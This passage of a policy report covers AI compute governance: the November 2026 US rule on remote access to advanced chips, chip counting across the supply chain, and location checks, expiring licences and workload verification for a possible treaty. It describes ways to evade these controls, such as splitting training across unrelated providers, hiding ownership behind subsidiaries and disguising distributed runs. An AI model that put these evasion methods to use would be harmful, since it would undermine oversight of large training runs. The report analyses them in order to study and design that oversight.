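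The department now says the old rules already required a supplier to get a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the department's claims about past deployments "contestable". Nvidia used a similar threshold in November 2026, when it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

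Even on the department's reading, a Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in a data centre that had 10,000. At 40% utilisation, the 5,000 chips would repeat the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example in about six months.

It is unclear how much of Johor's capacity Chinese companies lease. The headline of Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) describes their share as high, but the Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's investment ministry did not have the customer details even after the new US rule took effect. It also cites an analyst at MBSB Research, who told a Malaysian newspaper that Malaysia had never required operators to disclose their customers and that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements.

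One disputed case shows that several companies can stand between a chip and its user. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL. YTL calls suggestions that it helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and says it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). If both accounts are accurate, YTL knew about the building and Speedmatrix knew about the chips, but only Speedmatrix and Alibaba knew what the chips were used for.

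### What the November 2026 rule requires

The US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved) to companies from restricted countries. According to the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the restricted countries are Macau and the two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Because the rule governs chips sent abroad, it seems not to cover data centres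 inside the United States.

A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital.

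The duty to get a licence also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator must then get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

Enforcement relies mainly on customer checks. A chip supplier has to ask what a data centre's operator knows about its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An operator that refuses to answer may therefore be unable to buy more chips, which gives the department some power over foreign operators that it could hardly investigate itself. It has less power over an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

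Data centres that were already providing restricted customers with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume", though according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) it is reasonable to assume the same 12 million applies.

Recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media, are exempt unless they generate text, images or software. The supplier must report the arrangement, but the same chips could also train a language model, so the exemption's value depends on whether anyone can check what the customer runs. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by saying that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

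The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. This closes the licence-free route through South-East Asia. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but the limit on remote access still applies to them.

### How much training the limit allows

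An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform

750 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and in a year a little over 9 × 10²⁴. The table compares this allowance with the legal thresholds and with two well-known models. The last column shows how many allowances of 750 H100s a developer would need to finish the run in 90 days.

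| Training compute | Point of comparison | Time on 750 H100s | Allowances needed for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on training | 39 days | 1 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 months | 2 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: additional duties | 13 months | 5 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 years | 9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 11 years | 44 |

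The times would be shorter in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed without changing its TPP. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation could exceed the EU's threshold in a little over six months.

The US rule limits how fast a customer can compute, but training thresholds limit total computation, so a customer who stays under 12 million TPP could still pass any threshold eventually. That is a minor problem for export controls, because a company that takes two years to train a model the size of GPT-4 is no threat to the leading laboratories. It would be a serious problem for a ban like the one in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A customer using the full 12 million TPP could break that ban in under six weeks. That allowance is about 47 times as large as the biggest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

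For export controls, the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent matters more. That total depends on whether customers at a data centre each have their own allowance or share one, which is unclear from lawyers' descriptions of the limit. The National Law Review (2026) describes it as access for "a company", which suggests separate allowances. WilmerHale writes that the department counts the access "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests a shared one.

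Chinese companies would need 880 allowances to rent the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, Epoch AI's central estimate for all the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If each customer at a data centre has its own allowance, 44 companies could reach that total by each renting from 20 unconnected data centres. If all the Chinese customers at a data centre share one allowance, they would need 880 unconnected data centres, sixteen times as many as Malaysia has in operation. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies commenting on the rule address both the threshold and how capacity is added up.

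### Dividing the work between providers

A customer that wants more than one allowance can rent from several unrelated providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "compute structuring". In banking, structuring means splitting deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Each provider hosts a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data, and the copies periodically exchange what they have learned. Newer methods need far less communication, so ordinary internet connections may be enough for a single run spread over many small sites.

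A lot of AI work doesn't need such an exchange. A laboratory could run small experiments with one provider, serve its finished models from a second, and prepare training data on a third. Each job can stay below the limit even when the laboratory's total use is several times the limit.

A provider knows the name on the account, the number of chips, the hours and roughly how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally know what the same customer rents elsewhere. The clause on linked data centres may not help much. A customer who merges copies of a model across five providers has arguably linked their data centres, but each provider's duty depends on what it knows. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Even so, a provider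 that has seen only a fifth of the work may have no reason to be suspicious.

Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a divided training run from the volume of data and the network addresses it goes to. Citing a 2023 paper by Egan and Heim, they say this will be hard unless providers share information, and that a developer could probably disguise the pattern. They are uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

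Shared records would let a regulator add up rentals split between providers. Suppose five providers each rent 700 H100s to a different subsidiary of the same Chinese company. Each contract is below the limit, so no provider needs a licence. But if all five had to report the customer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates, the regulator could see that one company was renting 3,500 chips without seeing any of its code or data. That many chips could pass the EU's training threshold in less than three months.

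The US rule leaves operators to do most of this adding up. Katten advises each operator to track how much compute it allocates to a customer group across its linked sites. This would catch a customer with five accounts at one company, but not a customer with one account at each of five companies. The rule's monthly reports list the parties, their ultimate parents and the quantity of chips, but they cover hardware shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries, not rental contracts. Malaysia may come closer to a shared record. It plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import, and the investment ministry says it will continually collect customer information. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

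A register would still miss providers in countries that do not require reports, and it would fail if the customer could hide that the five subsidiaries had the same owner.

### Ownership, privacy and cost

Establishing ownership may be the hardest part. Megaspeed and its parent company, Swiftdata, both have their headquarters in Singapore. But Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as security. A lender with a claim on the equipment doesn't necessarily control the borrower, and a check of the parent company's address would show no link to China. A related company, MSFusion, was a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its only shareholder was a company with "Cayman Holdings" in its name. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the new rule as requiring suppliers to consider control as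 well as ownership. That seems the right test, but a data-centre operator with a few compliance staff will often be unable to apply it.

The privacy objection is weaker for a register of customers than for checks on what they do with the chips. Banks already identify their customers, and a regulator could keep rental contracts confidential. The MBSB Research analyst recommended a secure reporting system of this kind for Malaysia. But some parts of the US rule, such as the exemption for recommender systems and the provision on training models for Chinese companies, depend on how customers use the chips. To apply them, an operator has to ask customers about their products and their own clients, information that many businesses would regard as trade secrets.

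The rule also imposes costs on data centres in friendly countries, which must screen their customers even if they have never dealt with China. Katten advises lenders to check for export-control risk too. These costs matter in Malaysia, where data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of all approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Caixin reports that the rating agency S&P expects operators to find it harder to service their debts because of pressure on rents, lost customers and extra capital spending. Other analysts expect Malaysian construction firms to suffer little, because they build mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The burden therefore falls mostly on operators with Chinese customers, and American companies gain an advantage over their competitors.

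Allied governments might resent this, and the rule needs their help. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia has cooperated so far. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the Malaysian government advised data centres not to serve any of them.

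Customers could also turn to chips that US rules do not cover. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). One Malaysian bank analyst thinks cloud companies may start buying from several chip suppliers. But switching to another American designer would still leave them subject to US rules, which also cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. They would need chips designed and made in China, where factories have so far struggled to make enough good ones. Nvidia's objection would be much stronger if Huawei began exporting competitive chips in large numbers.

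The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the department has the authority to impose every part of the rule without such a law.

The rule is too new for there to be evidence of its effect. Existing services can continue until February 2027, and the department is accepting comments until 19 January. Just before the rule's release, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres, which suggests that they valued it and expected it to become scarce. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences the department grants. By default, the department will refuse direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but it will consider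 applications to rent them out case by case.

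## Can every new and existing chip be counted?

A determined government could probably count nearly all new AI chips, because few companies can make them. Finding the chips already sold is much harder. A ban on large training runs requires doing both, since old chips can be used to train a forbidden model just as new ones can.

### From design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a factory called a foundry. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A packaging plant joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data quickly enough to keep them running. A server maker installs the finished chips, usually eight to a machine, and sells the machines to a data centre.

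The table draws on MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, Epoch AI's data on chip sales and ownership, and a US list of approved packaging companies.

| Step | Companies involved | Records a regulator could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Five major designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Orders to foundries, sales to each customer |
| Lithography machines | One maker of the most advanced type, ASML | Deliveries, servicing visits |
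| Fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips | Wafers processed, working dies per wafer |
| HBM | Three main suppliers: SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sent to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | TSMC packages many high-end chips; the US list has 24 companies | Finished chips, serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Many, including Super Micro | Chips in each server, name of the buyer |
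| Data centre | Five US companies own 71% of compute; many others own the rest | Inventories, electricity use |

A regulator would learn most by comparing these records. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers, each with 60 large dies, and reports that 70% of the dies work. The packaging plant should receive 42,000 dies. If 75% actually worked, the foundry could divert 3,000 good dies by recording them as scrap. That is more than the roughly 2,500 H100s a hidden project would need to repeat a GPT-4-sized training run within a year.

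Inspectors would therefore have to check the scrap too. They could also catch the fraud by tracking HBM, because whoever took the 3,000 dies would need several stacks of memory for each. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this accounting from outside. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the share of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and HBM that the leading chip designers use.

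Barnett considers tracking new production "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold and distributed. A rival supply chain would also be slow to appear. He points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Even established manufacturers need years to add capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

### The world's stock of chips

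By January 2026, companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A New York Times article from July, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), cites Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. The first number measures capacity, while the second counts chips, some of which are much faster than an H100 and others slower.

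The computing power added to the stock of chips each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold.

Ownership is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself.

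According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the shares at about 75% and 15%, but they count only the large clusters in their dataset.

The Chinese figures are less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI bases its estimates of each country's share partly on customs records, which are poor evidence about chips that smugglers declared as something else.

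This concentration makes it easy to count most of the world's compute. Epoch AI cannot compel anyone to disclose information, yet its *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. Outsiders still cannot count exactly. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) could only place Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips between 2 and 3 million. A regulator could order Amazon to report the exact number.

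The difficulty is counting the 29% of compute that the five companies do not own, which comes to more than 4 million H100-equivalents. A hidden project of 2,500 H100s would be one part in 6,000 of the world's stock as of January 2026, so a count that was 99.9% complete could still miss several such projects. Each time the stock doubles, a regulator can leave only half as large a share uncounted without risking missing a project of that size.

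### What a register would miss

A chip register could work like a vehicle register. The packaging plant would enter each chip's serial number, and the seller and buyer would each report any later transfer. A chip would come off the register only after its last owner proved that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would compare the register with the chips they found in data centres. A similar comparison revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed. Inspectors would have to read the serial number electronically from the chip itself, because smugglers can move stickers.

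If a register covered every new chip from a certain date and the total stock of compute kept doubling every nine months, the register would include half of all compute after nine months and about 94% after three years. But the missing 6% would be every chip made before the register began, except those that had broken. The stock as of January 2026 would be enough for 6,000 hidden projects.

To find these older chips, a government would start from the manufacturers' sales records and ask each buyer where the chips are now. This should work for chips sold to a company like Microsoft, but less well for chips that have passed through several resellers. Resale will probably become more common as data centres replace their hardware. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) mentions that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s. Smuggled chips would be even harder to find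 because, as Barnett notes, they may have left no formal records to follow.

Scher and colleagues would supplement the sales records with intelligence work, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. These methods are better suited to finding a large cluster than a few dozen chips in an office.

Gaming graphics cards can also train AI models, though they have less memory than data-centre chips and slower connections to one another. Registering them would mean tracking the computers of millions of private people, so a register would probably leave them out. A warehouse full of gaming cards could still exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and authorities would have to detect it from bulk purchases or electricity use.

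Barnett expects that some states will have large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to register them. If declared military sites were exempt, a rival would have no way of knowing whether a site held 500 chips or 50,000.

He also warns that states which expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A treaty would take months or years to negotiate, and everyone would know that it was coming, while a stockpile could be built quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of 2,500 H100s in under three hours.

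Governments could reduce this problem by starting the register well before they agree on any limits. Stockpiles bought after the register starts would at least have a recorded buyer. Starting early would cost less than searching for the chips later, and it wouldn't commit anyone to a ban.

### Chips made in China

Registers based on the records of TSMC and its suppliers do not cover chips that Chinese factories make. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC is its main manufacturer in China. Huawei produced about 450,000 Ascends in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, according to You et al. Together these have about as much computing power as 710,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the compute smuggled into China in the same two years.

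Estimates of Huawei's output vary a lot. For 2025, the investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 chips and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei got dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, about three quarters of Huawei's chips in 2025 contained major foreign parts.

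The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has about 80% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. But Tang and Tran write that Nvidia's H200 is generally thought to have better software, work better in large clusters and do more computing per watt. According to a September 2026 report by the Russian business magazine *Inc.*, leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly for inference.

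Huawei has since put the Ascend 950 into large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei also claims that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own estimate, published without sales figures. Nvidia is also easier to outsell there because it has stopped selling its better chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

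Two shortages limit Chinese production, and the first is of lithography machines. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so SMIC has to use an older type. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made. SMIC had packed the circuits more densely than before, but the processor was still much less energy-efficient than foreign ones.

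The other shortage is of HBM. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, and the United States bars all three main suppliers from selling it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has reportedly begun early trial production. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. The company recently raised the price of one Ascend model by 60%, citing a component shortage.

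### Closing the foundry route

Huawei's use of TSMC's dies shows that a foundry in a friendly country can supply a banned customer. The customer states how fast the chip will be when it submits the design, and the foundry may be unable to check that claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) found that contracts can forbid foundries from analysing design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order a fairly small chip and hire a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the limits.

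In January 2025 the bureau reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is one of 33 approved companies, or if the designer is headquartered in a trusted country and supplies information for reports to the bureau. From April 2026, designers in trusted countries also had to apply for approval. Otherwise the foundry, or an approved packaging company, must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without HBM.

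These tests are crude, but foundries and packaging companies can apply them without trusting the customer. The bureau had earlier treated 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign, but it had learned that smaller chips could exceed the performance limits.

The rule describes persistent attempts by Chinese and other buyers to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It doesn't name the companies whose conduct prompted it, but Huawei's supply from TSMC is the obvious example. The rule also requires foundries to report every quarter which AI chips they made for designers that are not yet approved, and how many. These reports leave out approved designers such as Nvidia, Google and AMD, so they are far from a full register.

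Congress may soon tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment as well. Under the MATCH Act, US officials would negotiate with allies for a period and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, whether or not their governments agree. Eastland reported in Business Standard in December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The defence bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Companies like ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier version of the act would have banned them from doing.

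### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Tang and Tran partly agree with Nvidia's argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers, because they think each added layer of monitoring may shorten the time that China depends on US technology. But they see no sign that selling H200s would preserve that dependence. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and has made some imports conditional on buying domestic chips.

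The evidence suggests that Huawei is short of parts rather than customers. Huawei says it has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it can't meet demand at home, and it has raised prices by 60%, which a company with unsold stock would not do. A ban on Nvidia chips would help Huawei if it lacked buyers, but more orders would do little for its output until it can get more dies and memory, which the equipment and HBM controls make harder.

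Profits from a protected market can pay for new factories and research, so Nvidia's argument may become stronger over time. The controls on chips probably do encourage Chinese chipmakers, but for now the controls on equipment and memory hold them back more. Nobody has a good estimate of when that might reverse.

Nvidia's argument also leaves out the effect of chip exports on US supply. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that factories are already working at their limits, so H200s made for China displace newer chips for US buyers. It concludes that the United States loses more computing power from each H200 exported than China gains.

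### Counting each other's factories

US export controls try to keep China's chip industry small. A treaty between the two countries would instead have to let each country make chips as long as the other could count them. American inspectors would want SMIC's figures for wafers and working dies. Chinese inspectors would want the same figures from TSMC, which both the company and Taiwan would find hard to accept. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory.

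Inspectors would not need to see the designs. They could count the wafers going in and the finished chips and scrap coming out, and use simple measures such as transistor counts to decide which chips belong on the register. But factories closely guard the share of dies that work as a commercial secret, and a cheating factory would falsify that number.

The existing controls make this openness more dangerous for China. Huawei may well be hiding the name of its HBM supplier because the United States could sanction that supplier. A treaty would require China to disclose the name, and if the treaty later collapsed, the United States would know which company to target. China would therefore have good reason to demand relief from the equipment controls first. That relief would let China produce more chips, which inspectors would also have to count.

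Past production would remain in dispute even if inspectors counted every new chip accurately. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. Different definitions may explain part of that gap, but the American side would still have to work out the true number from Chinese factory records and then find the chips.

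## Can chips be made to report where they are and what they do?

A chip register depends on people honestly reporting who has each chip and where. Some proposed checks use the chip itself, so they rely less on honesty. Software can already confirm roughly where some chips are, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some customers to install it. Checking what a chip computes, or stopping it remotely, is much harder, especially if the chip belongs to a government that wants to cheat.

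### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading method of location verification times how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that particular chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

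Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a correct reply after 10 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

300 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. It is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light and computing the signature takes time.

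A slow reply proves much less. A delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is busy. A smuggler can easily add delay but can't remove it. If he left a small computer in Johor to forward the random number to a chip in China, the reply would arrive too late. To fool the server, he would have to get the secret key out of the chip, so the method's security depends on how well the chip protects that key.

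*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The think tank CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

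Location checks would probably have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme early, because non-working replicas cannot sign a random number, whatever stickers they carry. A smuggler could still disconnect the real chips from the internet, and then the seller would know that they were missing but not where they were. That is useful for export controls because the seller can refuse the customer's next order. It is less useful for a treaty if the missing chips are already enough for a forbidden run. A chip's location also does not show whether a Chinese company is renting it.

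Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, is the largest attempt so far. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the company will require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". The software collects operating data from each server and uses communication delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about one in 200 of the AI chips in the world's data centres.

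Nvidia Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically authenticate chips from the Blackwell generation onwards, but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A dishonest operator of Hopper chips might therefore be able to send false data. Nvidia has not said when foreign neoclouds must start using the system, or exactly how locations will be verified during audits.

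Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly technically infeasible. Nvidia now offers location checks for free, so it is hard to maintain that they are infeasible. They are still partly untested, because running the software for cooperative customers does not show how it would perform against smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act

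Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, according to the U.S. Congress's published text. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

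The bill has become more flexible since then. In June 2026 its House sponsor proposed a new version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Location checks with a landmark server would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits. A company headquartered in the United States could instead certify at intervals that it still had all its chips, provided it kept secure control of them.

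Allowing audits is a weakness because replicas can fool auditors, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. The June text allows the Commerce Department to require stronger mechanisms where smuggling is more likely, which could avoid the problem.

The June text gives the department 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it intends to require, 270 days to propose rules, and one year to finalize them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would start around the end of 2027. The department would then look for improvements every year from 2028 to 2031. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be a partial register.

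The Act does not direct the department to require off-switches or changes to a chip's hardware. It excludes chips inside the United States, and the department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. So the Act could help against smuggling, but it would not provide what a treaty needs.

In November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last committee chairman who needed to approve the Act did so on 3 December. Eastland's sources said the Act and two related bills had changed little, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the June deadlines and definitions may differ in the final version.

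### Licences that expire

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it cannot stop the chip from working. A time-limited operating licence could. The researcher Petrie has the most detailed design, as described by Ansari. It spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. Renewing the allowance takes four steps:

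1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to a licensing authority.
2. The authority decides whether the chip may continue. If so, it signs a licence containing that number.
3. The block checks the signature and tops up its allowance. An old licence does not work, because it contains a different number.
4. If no valid licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the block disables the part of the chip it controls.

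Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks. Nobody has built the design. RAND, a US research organisation, describes a milder version in which an expired licence slows the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

The length of the licence matters a lot. Suppose a hidden project obtains 2,500 H100s whose owner has just renewed their licences for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the licences expired, well over the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Seven-day licences would stop the chips at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but a technical failure at the licensing authority could then shut down every legitimate data centre within a week.

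Whoever signs the licences can also deliberately shut down other countries' computers. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a system run by the United States would give it this power over nearly every country that buys them. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

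Some proposals would require signatures from several governments. If all of them had to sign, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority was enough, the United States and China would each worry about being outvoted. A unanimity rule might work in a treaty between those two countries, since either could already stop cooperating at any time, but other countries would have little reason to accept it.

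Location checks also carry a commercial risk, because foreign buyers may suspect that the chips have a hidden off-switch and have no easy way to check. If those buyers turn to Huawei instead, American regulators will be unable to track their chips at all. The June text does not mention off-switches, which may help reassure buyers, though a later Congress could change the law.

### Checking what a chip computes

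Treaty inspectors would need workload verification to tell forbidden training from permitted inference. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange updates to the model. Inference needs fewer chips per request, and the load rises and falls with demand. An operator can see these differences in power use, network traffic and chip activity without reading code or data.

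Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on disguised training runs. Even without cheating, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 permitted jobs, so inspectors would need another way to check each one. Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and developers adjust it based on the quality of those answers, which means that much of the computation used in training is inference.

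Another approach is for the developer to declare each training run and for inspectors to check the declaration. During the run, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data came next. It also gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so it cannot alter the copies later unnoticed. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust. If they start from the same weights and use the same data and code, they should arrive at the next saved copy.

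Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. If 5% of a run's 1,000 stretches were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would expose at least one about 95% of the time. But the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to allow small deviations without letting a cheat exploit them. They would also have to rule out data or code designed to fool the check. Ansari says these methods still need research.

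Repeating a run confirms that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding up all the declared work and comparing it with what the data centre could have done, using sensors such as power meters.

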